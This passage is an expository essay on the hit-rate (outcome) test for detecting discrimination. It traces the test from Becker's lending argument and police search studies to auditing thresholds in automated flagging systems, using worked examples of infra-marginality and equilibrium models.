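# The hit-rate test for discrimination in automated flagging and screening

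## What the hit-rate test is and how a flagging system works

The hit-rate test is a statistical method for detecting discrimination in decisions to search, inspect or investigate people. For example, an analyst takes a set of police searches and calculates how often searches of each group found contraband. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers seem to be searching that group on weaker evidence. Economists and statisticians call this the outcome test. Auditors can apply the same reasoning to a model that flags social-media posts, payment accounts, benefit claims or job applications for review.

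California publishes police search figures that can be used for the hit-rate test. The Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *Annual Report 2026* covers about 5.1 million stops that 533 law enforcement agencies made in 2024. In consent searches, where the officer asks permission first, officers found something in 24.16% of searches of people they perceived as White and 16.59% of searches of people they perceived as Black. An officer who asks White drivers only when the signs are fairly strong, and Black drivers when the signs are faint, would produce a gap like this. The inference from such a gap, in the words of *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017), is that officers are searching minorities "on the basis of less evidence".

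Cherkauskas, Engel and Corsaro (2026), in *Understanding Disparities in Policing Outcomes*, a guide to police statistics, restrict the hit-rate test to searches that officers choose to make, because a compulsory search doesn't show how much suspicion an officer requires before searching. Consent searches only partly meet this condition. The officer chooses whom to ask, but the driver can refuse. If drivers with something to hide refuse more often in one group than in another, hit rates could differ even when officers apply the same standard to both. The direction of the gap also varies. PPIC's *Have Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops Narrowed*, a brief from the Public Policy Institute of California, finds that officers search Black and Latino people more often than White people and that these searches are mostly less likely to find anything. In 2023, however, searches during police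 department stops found contraband on Black people more often than on White people.

### Becker's argument about loans

The reasoning comes from economics, where it was applied to lending. Gary Becker, who won the Nobel prize in 1992, had proposed in a 1957 book that prejudice be treated as a taste that people will pay to indulge. An employer who dislikes a group gives up profit to avoid hiring from it, and the lost profit measures the discrimination. This measure is hard to use because employers' accounts don't record the profit they gave up.

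Becker's *Nobel Lecture* (1993) suggests a way round this for banks. Studies of mortgage lending had compared how often banks approved minority and White applicants with similar incomes and credit histories, and had typically concluded that banks rejected Black applicants too often. Becker thought they should instead have checked whether banks' loans to minorities were more profitable than their loans to White people, counting defaults, interest rates and other factors. A bank that dislikes minority applicants will accept a White applicant from whom it expects almost no profit, and reject a minority applicant with the same prospects. Because it holds minority applicants to a higher standard, it should earn more on the loans it does make to them.

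Discrimination against a group leads to better results from its members in lending but worse results in police searches, because people want loans and don't want to be searched. A bank that discriminates holds applicants from that group to a higher standard, so those it approves repay more often. An officer who discriminates searches members of the group on weaker suspicion, so those searches find contraband less often.

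Later writers usually credit the test to Becker's book and article together, which simplifies the history. Becker's December 1992 lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, has a section on discrimination but no loan argument; he added that in the printed version in June 1993. Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, gives priority to Richard Peterson, who studied sex discrimination in consumer lending in 1981.

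The argument entered public debate as a defense of the banks. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had published a study of mortgage discrimination in 1992, and critics, including Becker, objected to its method. According to Tootell, who co-wrote the study, they complained that looking at default rates would have explained why minorities had more trouble getting loans. Galster says that people who argued this way saw that minority borrowers did not default less than White ones and concluded that lenders did not discriminate. He rejects that conclusion because the average borrower is a poor guide to the borrower who barely qualified, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

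### The benchmark test and its denominator

Becker rejected the procedure that statisticians call the benchmark test, which compares how often decision makers search, stop or refuse members of each group. Cherkauskas and colleagues describe the usual calculation for police stops, which divides each group's share of the stops by its share of a reference population, then divides the minority group's result by the majority's. In California, officers perceived 12.09% of the people they stopped as Black and 31.28% as White, while Black people made up 5.31% of residents and White people 32.63%. The quotients are about 2.28 and 0.96, so officers stopped Black Californians about 2.4 times as often as White Californians, relative to each group's population.

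That ratio describes a real difference in how people experience policing, but it can't establish whether officers used a double standard. Residents differ in how much they drive, where and when they drive, and whether they break traffic law, and some drivers are not residents. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, call this the qualified pool or denominator problem. To say that officers searched too many members of a group, an analyst has to know how many of them officers had good reason to search, and nobody knows that number.

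Analysts have tried benchmarks other than the census, including counts of drivers in crashes that were not their fault, roadside observations, and emergency calls. *Rethinking Racial Disparities in Police Stops*, a brief from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, argues that citywide population figures overstate bias, and Cherkauskas and colleagues report that benchmarks closer to actual risk tend to shrink or remove the disparity. I don't think these findings clear the police of bias, and the guide doesn't claim they do. Some of the better-fitting benchmarks come from police records, and if officers ticket one group too readily, a benchmark based on tickets will hide the excess.

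More data about each case helps less than one might hope. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) studies how area chairs, who decide which papers a conference accepts, treat papers from different groups. An analyst can compare papers with identical reviewer scores, but the chair has also read each paper, its full reviews and the authors' rebuttal. A gap in acceptance rates at equal scores may therefore reflect differences in merit that the scores don't capture.

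Here the outcome test has a large advantage. Its denominator is everyone whom officers searched, and the department has a list of them. The analyst also doesn't need to know what the officer saw. A nervous answer or a smell of cannabis may never be recorded, but if it was good evidence, that is reflected in whether the search found anything. In Cherkauskas and colleagues' example, 30% of searches of White drivers and 20% of searches of Black drivers end in a seizure. Calculating these rates requires no census, traffic survey or regression.

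### From score to confirmed violation

A flagging system makes the officer's decision based on a number instead of a suspicion. The details vary a lot between a social network and a benefits office, but the sequence of steps is much the same.

1. An item arrives: a post, an account, a claim or an application.
2. A model gives it a score, a number that expresses how likely the item is to be a violation. Developers have usually trained the model on past items whose outcome they knew, or thought they knew.
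3. The system compares the score with a threshold that the operator has chosen. If the score is above the threshold, the system flags the item.
4. The flag has a consequence. The system may delete the post, hold back the payment or put the case in a queue for an investigator.
5. Someone reviews the item, at once or after an appeal, and confirms the violation or rejects it.

The operator chooses the threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which tests commercial moderation services, separates performance measures that change with the threshold from those that summarise a model over all possible thresholds. Precision, the machine-learning term for the hit rate, changes with the threshold, so a vendor's model has its own hit rate at each threshold a customer might choose.

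The police vocabulary carries over as follows.

| Police search | Flagging system |
|---|---|
| Driver whom an officer stops | Item that the model scores |
| Officer's degree of suspicion | Score |
| Weakest suspicion on which the officer searches | Threshold |
| Search | Flag, then review |
| Contraband | Violation |
| Search that finds contraband | Hit: a flagged item that turns out to be a violation |
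| Search that finds nothing | Mistaken flag |

The comparison with police searches is imperfect. A model's score can be logged, which gives an auditor a numerical record of suspicion that police searches don't provide. However, a reviewer has to judge whether a post counts as hate speech, and a biased reviewer will bias the hit rate. Identifying cocaine found in a search doesn't depend on who was carrying it. A police search also imposes on the person and checks the suspicion at the same time, whereas a system that deletes posts automatically imposes the penalty first, and a check may follow only if the user complains.

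### Four rates from one table

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts from one group of users, and we know the true probability that each post breaks the rules. No real platform has this information. The posts fall into four probability bands.

| True probability of violation | Posts | Violations | Innocent posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
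| 5% | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

If the scores match these probabilities and the threshold is 50%, the system flags the top two bands. These bands hold 100 posts, 70 of them violations and 30 innocent. This example gives four rates.

- The flag rate is the share of the group's posts that the system flags: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- The hit rate is the share of flagged posts that are violations: 70 out of 100, or 70%.
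- The base rate is the share of all the group's posts that are violations, flagged or not: 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the group's innocent posts that the system flags: 30 out of 850, or about 3.5%.

People often mix up the hit rate and the false-positive rate because both depend on the same 30 mistaken flags. These make up 30% of all flags but 3.5% of innocent posts. A user whose post the system has just removed cares about the 30%, while one who has done nothing wrong and wonders whether to worry cares about the 3.5%.

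The rates also require different data. The platform can calculate the flag rate and the hit rate from ordinary records, provided someone reviews the flagged posts. The base rate and the false-positive rate also depend on the 900 posts that the system did not flag, 80 of which are violations in this example, so the platform must review a sample of those posts to estimate them. The benchmark test compares flag rates, and one would want the base rates to interpret the comparison. The outcome test compares hit rates, which requires only the flagged posts.

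A hit rate of 70% is high for police searches. California Policy Lab's *Racial Disparities in Searches During Police Stops* reports a hit rate of 27% for all searches in the state in 2023. The rate was highest for White people, at 30%.

Machine learning researchers also call the hit rate positive predictive value, and they often compare it across groups without Becker's argument in mind. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) audits COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, by looking for groups whose positive predictive value differs from a reference value by more than one percentage point. That audit treats the gap itself as the harm, whereas the outcome test treats a gap as evidence about the threshold.

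### What a lower threshold does to the hit rate

A second group also has 1,000 posts, with the same number of posts and violations in each band as the first group, but the operator sets this group's threshold at 30%. The system flags the same bands as it did for the first group, plus the 100 posts in the 40% band, of which 40 are violations.

The second group's flag rate is therefore 20%, double the first group's. Its hit rate is 110 out of 200, or 55%, compared with 70% for the first group. Its false-positive rate is 90 out of 850, or about 10.6%, so an innocent post from this group is three times as likely to be flagged. The lower threshold catches 40 violations that the higher one missed, but the base rate is 15% in both groups, and nothing about the users accounts for the difference in treatment.

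The fall in the hit rate is no accident of these numbers. If a system flags *n* items with hit rate *H*, and a lower threshold adds *m* items with hit rate *h*, the new hit rate is the weighted average

(*nH* + *mh*) / (*n* + *m*).

With the figures above, that is (100 × 70% + 100 × 40%) / 200 = 55%. The added items all lie below the old threshold and the original items all lie at or above it, so *h* is smaller than *H* and the average drops. The drop is small unless the added items are many and much less risky than the original ones.

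An auditor has to reason in the opposite direction, from hit rates of 70% and 55% to the conclusion that the second group faces a lower threshold. This inference works if the two groups are identical in every other respect. Real groups never are, so the inference needs additional support.

### The premises of the inference

The threshold here is the effective threshold, meaning the true probability of violation at which the system starts to flag a group's items, regardless of their scores. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) defines the test formally. Let *R* be the probability of the outcome given everything the decision maker knows about a case. The decision maker acts when *R* is at least *t*, where *t* may depend on the group. Discrimination means that *t* differs between groups. The hit rate is the average of *R* over all cases where *R* is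 at least *t*. Only the hit rate can be observed, so the test has to use it to draw conclusions about *t*. This inference rests on four premises.

1. The system flags an item when its probability of violation passes a threshold. If this is false, there is no threshold for the hit rate to reveal.
2. Review measures hits equally well in every group. If this is false, the gap may come from the reviewers and not from the flags.
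3. The average flagged item tells us about the marginal one, the item that only just meets the threshold. If this is false, two groups under the same threshold can have different hit rates.
4. A mistaken flag and a missed violation cost the same in each group. If this is false, a lower threshold for one group may be a sensible response to higher stakes.

These imply that the group with the lower hit rate faces a lower effective threshold, and that the difference is a double standard.

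The best threshold for flagging an item depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *m* be the harm from a mistaken flag, *v* the harm from a missed violation, and *p* the probability that an item is a violation. Leaving the item alone has an expected harm of *pv*, and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*m*, so flagging is better when *p* is greater than *m* / (*m* + *v*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed violation is three times as bad as a mistaken flag, it is 25%. A benefits office that could lose far more money on one kind of claim therefore has a reason to investigate that kind on weaker evidence, and if one group makes more such claims, its hit rate may be lower for that reason alone. Differences in harm can also justify a higher threshold. Wrongly stopping a payment does more damage to a family with no savings, which is a reason to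 demand stronger evidence before stopping it.

Cherkauskas and colleagues list similar assumptions for the police version of the test. Officers must have complete discretion over whom they search and must all decide in the same way. They must search only for contraband and not, for example, for their own safety. The groups must also have the same risk distributions, meaning that the chance of carrying contraband varies from person to person in the same way within each group. This last assumption is very strong, because it would make the premise about averages true but also assumes away most of the problem's difficulty. If police data reliably met it, the benchmark test would work nearly as well, since groups with the same spread of risk should have the same search rate under a common threshold.

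### Distaste, group statistics and mistaken beliefs

Even if all four premises hold and one group's effective threshold really is lower, we still do not know why. Becker's explanation was that officers, lenders or employers dislike the group and are willing to accept a loss to treat it worse, which economists call taste-based discrimination. For an officer, the loss is wasted searches.

Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory of statistical discrimination in the early 1970s. It describes a decision maker who doesn't dislike any group but uses accurate facts about groups to make up for incomplete information about individuals. Suppose two claimants from different groups submit identical paperwork, and past claims with such paperwork were fraudulent 55% of the time in the first claimant's group and 45% in the second's. An inspector with a threshold of 50% for everyone will investigate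 the first claimant and pay the second. This inspector treats the claimants differently while applying one threshold to correct probabilities, whereas the outcome test is meant to detect the use of different thresholds for different groups.

So equal hit rates would not show that a decision maker ignored group membership. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that their work, like most of the empirical literature, tests only for taste-based discrimination, even though American police may not lawfully use race to decide on a search except in narrow circumstances, such as when they have a specific suspect description. Galster similarly objects that if mortgage lenders treat race itself as a predictor of default, loan performance cannot be used to distinguish prejudice from the pursuit of profit. Even when statistics about a group are accurate, low expectations of the group may have helped make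 them so. Becker notes that such expectations can lead its members to invest less in education and training.

Mistaken beliefs, however, can produce the same hit rates as distaste. Suppose an inspector bears a group no ill will but overestimates the probability that its members' claims are fraudulent by 20 percentage points. The inspector applies a 50% threshold to everyone in good faith, but investigations of that group begin at a true probability of 30%. In the table of posts above, the same error would give a hit rate of 55%, just as if the operator had lowered the threshold on purpose. A model has no tastes, but its scores can also be too high for one group. A low hit rate in an automated system is therefore at least as much reason to suspect error as to suspect a deliberately separate threshold.

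Whether that counts as discrimination depends on the definition, and researchers disagree about it. Cherkauskas and colleagues define bias as prejudice and hold that the outcome test can measure disparities but never bias. Gaebler and Goel define discrimination as a difference in thresholds and are willing to infer it from police records. I suspect much of this disagreement is about words. A hit rate can't show what an officer feels about anyone, and a model feels nothing, but a hit rate might show how strong the evidence had to be for either one to act.

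## Why one threshold can give different hit rates

The outcome test infers a group's effective threshold from the mean risk of its flagged items. For a group *g* with threshold *t*, that mean is

*H* = E[*R* | *R* ≥ *t*, *g*],

where *R* is again an item's probability of violation, E stands for the mean, and the vertical bar restricts the mean to the group's items at or above the threshold. The same quantity is also a sum:

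*H* = *t* + E[*R* − *t* | *R* ≥ *t*, *g*].

The second term, the average excess, is how far above the threshold flagged items lie on average. Two groups' hit rates therefore differ by the difference in their thresholds plus the difference in their average excesses. The outcome test is reliable if the average excesses are about equal, but applying one threshold to everyone does not ensure that they are.

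This is the infra-marginality problem that Galster raised about mortgages. Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, gave the first detailed account of it for police searches. He warned that a lower average success rate for minority drivers does not prove a lower threshold. The name refers to cases well inside the margin, which the decision maker would select under any plausible threshold. Their outcomes are almost no help in locating the threshold, but each counts as much in the hit rate as a borderline case.

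### One threshold, two hit rates

Suppose a platform flags every post with a risk of at least 60%, whoever wrote it. Two groups of users each write 1,000 posts.

| True probability of violation | Group A: posts | Group A: violations | Group B: posts | Group B: violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 180 | 126 |
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 800 | 40 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 184 |

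The platform uses a 60% risk threshold for both groups and flags 200 posts from each. In group A, 160 of the flagged posts are violations, a hit rate of 80%. In group B, 144 are violations, a hit rate of 72%. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that the platform flags group B on weaker evidence. The least risky flagged post has a risk of 70% in both groups, and the whole gap in hit rates arises because half of group A's flagged posts are near-certain violations, compared with a tenth of group B's. On average, the risk of flagged posts exceeds the threshold by 20 points in group A and 12 points in group B.

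The flag rates don't reveal the error, because both are 20%. More data would make an auditor more confident in the same wrong conclusion. With 200 flags per group, a cautious auditor might attribute an eight-point gap to chance, but with 20,000 the auditor would rule chance out.

Acting on that conclusion would create the unfairness the auditor was looking for. To raise group B's hit rate to 80%, the platform could flag the 20 posts at 90% and only 20 of the 180 posts at 70%. It would then leave up 160 posts from group B that are just as risky as posts it removes from group A.

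Simoiu and colleagues give a starker example from policing, in which drivers of each race fall into two easily distinguished groups. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone above 10% find contraband in 75% of their searches of White drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. No driver has a risk between 1% and 50%, so the search records would be the same if the officers instead applied a threshold of 2% to White drivers and 49% to Black drivers, or the reverse.

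### Equal hit rates under a double standard

The outcome test can also miss a real double standard. Suppose group A and its 60% threshold stay the same, but the platform now flags group B's posts at 40% or above. Group B also has a different mix of posts: 200 with a 95% probability of being a violation, 100 with a 50% probability and 700 with a 5% probability. The platform flags 300 of group B's posts, of which 190 + 50 = 240 are violations. The hit rate is 80%, the same as group A's.

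The 100 group B posts with a 50% chance of being violations would have stayed up if they had come from group A, and half of them are innocent. This doesn't show in the hit rate because group B also has 200 near-certain violations, which raise the average. Both groups have a hit rate of 80% because group A's removed posts average 20 points above its 60% threshold, while group B's average 40 points above its 40% threshold.

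The platform flags 30% of group B's posts and 20% of group A's. Group B's higher base rate, 27.5% compared with 20%, doesn't explain the difference, because with a 60% threshold the platform would flag 200 of group B's posts, the same number as group A's. The platform could still offer the base rate as the explanation, and an auditor would need group B's risk distribution to find out that this was false. That distribution can't be worked out from the flag rate and the base rate.

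Apart from sampling error, a single hit rate sets an upper limit on the effective threshold, because an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. If an operator claims to flag only items with a risk of 60% or more, and careful review finds a hit rate of 50% for some group, the effective threshold for that group is below 60%. The hit rate doesn't set a lower limit, since a hit rate of 80% is compatible with a threshold of 79% or 10%. This is why comparisons between groups are much less secure.

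### The same figures with the thresholds reversed

Hit rates and flag rates together don't always show whether there is discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues construct an example with two hypothetical groups, red drivers and blue drivers. Officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. They search 64% of blue drivers and find contraband in 44% of those searches. Because officers search red drivers more often and find contraband less often, the benchmark test and the outcome test both point to discrimination against red drivers, but two sets of thresholds fit these figures.

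| | Search rate | Hit rate | Threshold | Average excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red drivers, in both versions | 71% | 39% | 30% | 9 points |
| Blue drivers, if officers favour them | 64% | 44% | 35% | 9 points |
| Blue drivers, if officers discriminate against them | 64% | 44% | 25% | 19 points |

If the blue threshold is 35%, the average excesses are equal and the five-point gap in hit rates reflects the five-point gap in thresholds. If the blue threshold is 25%, officers discriminate against blue drivers, and both tests identify the wrong group as the victim. No one could use search rates and hit rates alone to distinguish the two cases, however many stops the records covered.

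The reversal occurs even though blue drivers carry contraband about as often as red drivers. Simoiu and colleagues draw the risk distributions as beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The parameters they report for the reversed version imply base rates of about 35% for red drivers and 34% for blue. Risk varies more among blue drivers, with a standard deviation of about 17.6 points, compared with 8.5 for red drivers. Officers can see that many blue drivers are low-risk and don't search them, which keeps the search rate down. Many of the blue drivers they do search are clearly high-risk, which keeps the hit rate up. Simoiu and colleagues regard this case as ordinary.

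### Base rates and readability

Average excesses can differ because base rates differ, even if a model distinguishes scams from harmless posts equally well in both groups. Suppose that in each group, half of scam posts and 2% of harmless posts contain a link that the model recognises, perhaps because the writers of the harmless posts are warning others. But scams make up 20% of posts in one group and 10% in the other.

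Of 1,000 posts from the group with more scams, 100 scams and 16 harmless posts contain the link, so a post with the link is a scam 86% of the time. In the group with fewer scams, the numbers are 50 and 18, so a post with the link is a scam 74% of the time. The same link justifies less suspicion in the second group because scams are rarer there. Posts without the link are unlikely to be scams in either group. A platform with a 60% threshold therefore flags only the posts with the link and gets hit rates of 86% and 74%.

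Average excesses can also differ because the model has better information about one group than the other. The mean of *R* over all of a group's items is the base rate, however good that information is. Better information moves the values of *R* towards 0% and 100%, while poorer information leaves them closer to the base rate. For example, a group C might have 200 posts at 70% and 800 at 7.5%. Like group A, it has 200 violations per 1,000 posts and 200 posts above a threshold of 60%, but its hit rate is 70%, compared with group A's 80%.

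So the test can fail even when two groups have the same threshold, the same base rate and the same flag rate. Groups A and C could even contain identical posts, with group C's scored by a worse model that gave some obvious violations lower scores and some harmless posts higher ones.

Simoiu and colleagues suggest two reasons officers might find it harder to tell guilty drivers from innocent ones in one group. Innocent people who expect officers to mistreat them may act as nervously as guilty people, or people in one group may have had more practice at concealment. The first possibility is a problem for the outcome test, because past discrimination could itself alter the hit rates that auditors now use to detect discrimination. For a model that processes text, a simpler cause would be too few training examples written the way the group writes.

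A difference in spread can make both familiar tests wrongly indicate discrimination. Gaebler and Goel give the example of a bank that lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. It lends to 50% of one group and 38% of a second group, whose repayment probabilities are more widely spread. Among borrowers, 62% of the first group and 67% of the second repay. By either test, this looks like discrimination against the second group, which gets fewer loans and repays a larger share of them, although the bank applies one standard. Gaebler and Goel exclude such cases from their own test by assuming a monotone likelihood ratio, a condition on how the two risk distributions compare. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel argue in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that comparisons of error rates also suffer from infra-marginality.

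Ayres raises a separate difficulty called subgroup validity, where a sign may be good evidence of guilt in one group and poor evidence in another. Suppose a word is usually a threat in one community and usually a joke in another. A model that gives the word the same weight in both will have a lower hit rate for the community that jokes. Ayres lists this as a case where the outcome test overstates disparate treatment, meaning different treatment because of group membership, since the decision maker has applied one rule to everybody. For an audit of effective thresholds, however, the low hit rate reflects a real difference, because the model is flagging the second community's posts at a lower true probability of violation.

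Ayres concludes that the outcome test can still provide credible evidence of racial profiling, especially in combination with other kinds of evidence. That is reasonable for police records, where a single threshold would produce a very large gap in hit rates only if the groups had very different risk distributions. Gaps of the size in these examples are weaker evidence, because quite modest differences between groups can produce them.

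### If offenders respond to being searched

Some economists reply that people who break rules respond to the chance of being caught, and that their responses might even out the risks that make averages misleading. Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, turned this idea into a model of police and drivers.

Drivers differ in race and in other ways that officers can see, such as age or type of car. A driver gains *u* from carrying drugs if nobody searches the car, and loses *j* if an officer does. If officers search drivers of that type with probability *γ*, carrying drugs has an expected payoff of

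(1 − *γ*)*u* − *γj*.

Officers want to maximize the value of their finds minus the cost of searching. If a find is worth 1 and a search costs *t*, an officer gains by searching any type of driver whose probability of carrying drugs is above *t*.

If all drivers of some type carried drugs, officers would search every one of them, and carrying would no longer be worthwhile. If none of them carried drugs, officers would not search them, and carrying would be worthwhile again. The model's equilibrium lies between these extremes. Officers search the type just often enough to make the average gain from carrying zero, which happens when *γ* = *u* / (*u* + *j*). Drivers of the type carry drugs just often enough to make the average gain from searching zero, which happens when a share *t* of them carry. Drivers don't have to choose at random, because individual gains vary within a type and those with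 the most to gain carry.

A driver who gains 1 by carrying drugs undetected and loses 4 if searched breaks even when officers search 20% of such drivers. A driver who gains 2 and loses 3 breaks even at 40%, so officers search the second type twice as often. But if a search costs 30% of the value of a find, 30% of each type carry drugs, because officers would otherwise move their searches to whichever type carried more.

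Everyone officers might search therefore presents the same risk, *t*, so the average excess is zero and infra-marginality disappears. The groups can differ in their gains and losses, and officers can search one far more than the other, without affecting hit rates. The model represents prejudice as a lower perceived cost of searching one group, which lowers that group's hit rate by exactly the difference in cost.

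Knowles and colleagues applied this to 1,590 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between January 1995 and January 1999. The state police kept these records under the settlement of a racial profiling lawsuit, so the data can't show how officers behaved before the lawsuit. Black drivers made up 63% of those searched but, according to an earlier study, 18% of drivers on the road. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers, 32% of searches of White drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers.

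Chance could easily account for the difference between 34% and 32%. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the figures were consistent with officers who wanted to maximise arrests and had no prejudice against Black drivers. The figure for Hispanic drivers, from only 97 searches, suggested prejudice against them. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, qualifies the finding about Black drivers for the case where officers value only large drug finds.

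### Objections to the model

The conclusion about Maryland depends on the model, because without it a double standard could still produce nearly equal hit rates. Simoiu and colleagues summarise Engel and Tillyer's objection that the model needs drivers and officers to be rational actors and every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. Engel (2008), in *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research*, also rejects the test's assumptions and concludes that the test can't establish whether officers are profiling, though low hit rates can help to show that disparities exist.

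Hit rates would even out without perfect knowledge, even if drivers badly misjudged their chances of being searched, as long as two conditions held. More searching would have to reduce carrying in every type of driver, and officers would have to keep shifting searches towards the types more likely to be carrying contraband until no differences in hit rates remained.

A more telling objection is that if everyone officers search presents the same risk, as in the model, nothing about a driver except race can help predict whether a search will succeed. Anwar and Fang (2005), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, point out that this conflicts with the guidelines for troopers, which require them to base searches on the driver's characteristics and demeanour and on what is in plain view. A driver with drugs in the car may behave differently because of them, and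 an officer can notice. Once the model allows for such evidence, infra-marginality returns.

Anwar and Fang studied Florida Highway Patrol records in which searches succeeded 25.1% of the time for White drivers, 20.9% for Black drivers and 11.5% for Hispanic drivers. By the reasoning of Knowles and colleagues, these gaps mean troopers were prejudiced against both minorities. Anwar and Fang argue that even gaps this large may not prove prejudice, and instead use a test that compares troopers of different races.

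The model also fails if officers can't deter everyone. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Dharmapala and Ross (2003) note that police never see most of the cars that pass. A driver who gains 1 by carrying drugs undetected and loses 4 if caught will stop carrying them only when the chance of a search reaches 20%. If officers see one car in ten, that chance can't exceed 10%, even if they search every such driver they see. Drivers in this position, whom Dharmapala and Ross call dealers, always carry drugs. Their risk is 100%, far above any threshold, so the average risk among searched drivers again differs from the risk at the threshold.

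Suppose police find drugs in 34% of searches in each of two groups. In the first group, everyone they search has a 34% chance of carrying drugs. In the second, a tenth of the people they search are dealers who always carry drugs, and the rest have about a 27% chance. The hit rates are equal, but officers search the non-dealers in the second group on weaker evidence. Dharmapala and Ross find that the Maryland data for Black men are consistent with prejudice, no prejudice or reverse discrimination, depending on which drivers one assumes officers can deter.

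Persico and Todd (2004), in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, defend the model by generalising it. They show that hit rates are still equal when unbiased officers have different search costs, and when offenders can disguise themselves as members of a group that police search less. They also test the prediction on 2,288 vehicle searches in Wichita, Kansas, in 2001. Hit rates were between 22% and 23% for Black and White drivers and 19% for Hispanic drivers, differences that chance could explain. Hit rates were also similar for men and women.

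However, searches succeeded 23% of the time at night and 17% by day, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Persico and Todd suggest that night searches may cost more, for example because police are paid more at night. That may be true, but a defender of the model could explain almost any gap this way, including one between racial groups.

They also cite a table of hit rates from 16 studies, in which they see that Black and White hit rates differ little compared with search rates. This pattern is loose. Washington State reported hit rates of 32% for White drivers and 21% for Black drivers, and Charlotte, North Carolina, reported 30.9% and 24.2%. In three more of the studies, the White rate exceeds the Black or minority rate by over five points. The model predicts the roughly equal hit rates found in the remaining places, but as group A and group B showed, different thresholds can also produce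 equal rates by coincidence.

Persico and Todd concede that their test fails if a police chief directs searches to minimise crime. Such a chief cares how many offences an extra search prevents, not how many it finds. If 100 more searches would prevent five offences in one group and one in another, the chief should move searches towards the group that responds more, until an extra search prevents as many offences in one group as in the other. At that point the groups may still offend at different rates. Dominitz and Knowles (2005) prove in *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* that, without further assumptions, unbiased policing of this kind is compatible with a gap in hit rates in either direction. To infer bias, an analyst would need to know how strongly each group responds to being searched, for instance that the group with more crime responds less.

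### Whether posters, spammers and fraudsters adjust

Knowles and colleagues thought their analysis would extend to settings such as baggage searches at airports. Whether it extends to automated flagging depends on how closely rule-breakers and operators resemble the drivers and officers in the model.

Someone who posts an insult in anger is not much like the drivers. To adjust, this person would need some idea of how often the system flags similar users, and would have to care enough about the consequences to hold back. Many people who break a platform rule probably don't know what it is, let alone how strictly a model enforces it. Closer scrutiny won't reduce their violations, so the risks among their group's posts stay as uneven as before.

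Spammers do weigh gains against losses, but they have little to lose. A spammer who gains 1 from every message that gets through and loses 0.05 for every message removed will keep spamming until the system removes about 95% of the messages. If the system examines only 90% of messages, no threshold is low enough to make spamming unprofitable. These spammers are in the same position as Dharmapala and Ross's dealers. A group that contains many of them will have a high hit rate, and the operator could apply a very low threshold to everyone else in the group before the hit-rate test detected it.

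Spammers also respond by rewording their messages. Persico and Todd's extension covers offenders who disguise themselves, but it applies only if officers notice and shift their searches toward the group the offenders imitate. A fixed model doesn't adjust this way, so reworded messages get low scores and go through until the operator retrains it. Meanwhile, the risks of the items it flags need not become more equal.

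The model seems to fit benefit fraud better, because a claimant can face real penalties and an organised group that submits many claims can learn which ones the office pays. But if the office also counts honest mistakes as violations, some of its hits are claims by people who misunderstood a form. They didn't decide to offend, so they can't have weighed the chance of an investigation.

A model with a fixed threshold also differs from the officers, who in equilibrium search only some drivers of each type and shift their efforts whenever one type becomes more rewarding. The model flags everything that scores above the threshold and nothing below it. One organisation sets that threshold for the whole system, much like the police chief in Persico and Todd's concession. If the organisation aims to prevent violations and not merely to catch them, unbiased flagging would not produce equal hit rates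 even if offenders adjusted perfectly.

An auditor can use the scores to check whether a group's average flagged item is as risky as its marginal one. In an appendix, Knowles and colleagues note that the chance of finding drugs should rise with an officer's suspicion if drivers don't respond to searches, and should be constant if they do. They could not test this because they had no record of what officers saw, but an operator that logs scores has such a record. An auditor can sort a group's flagged items into bands by score and compare the bands' hit rates. If the rates are all the same, the average and marginal items are equally risky, whatever the reason, and the hit rate is a fair measure of that group's threshold. In group A, the hit rate would climb from 70% in the lower band to 90% in the upper one. Developers build models to produce scores that rise with risk, so the better a model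 ranks the items it flags, the less an auditor can rely on equilibrium to make the outcome test valid.

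## What a lower threshold means when a model decides

Auditors of police searches rely on hit rates because officers don't write down how much suspicion they require. A flagging system's threshold is written in its settings, for example as "flag everything that scores 80% or more", and an auditor with access can simply read it. If the same number applies to every group, there may seem to be nothing left to infer from hit rates.

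But the threshold in the settings applies to scores, which are only a model's estimates, while the effective threshold is a true probability. Let *c*(*s*) be the share of a group's items with score *s* that are violations. The scores are calibrated for the group if *c*(*s*) = *s* at every score, so that 70% of the items scored 70% are violations. When a system flags every item with a score of at least *t*, and risk rises with the score, the group's effective threshold is *c*(*t*).

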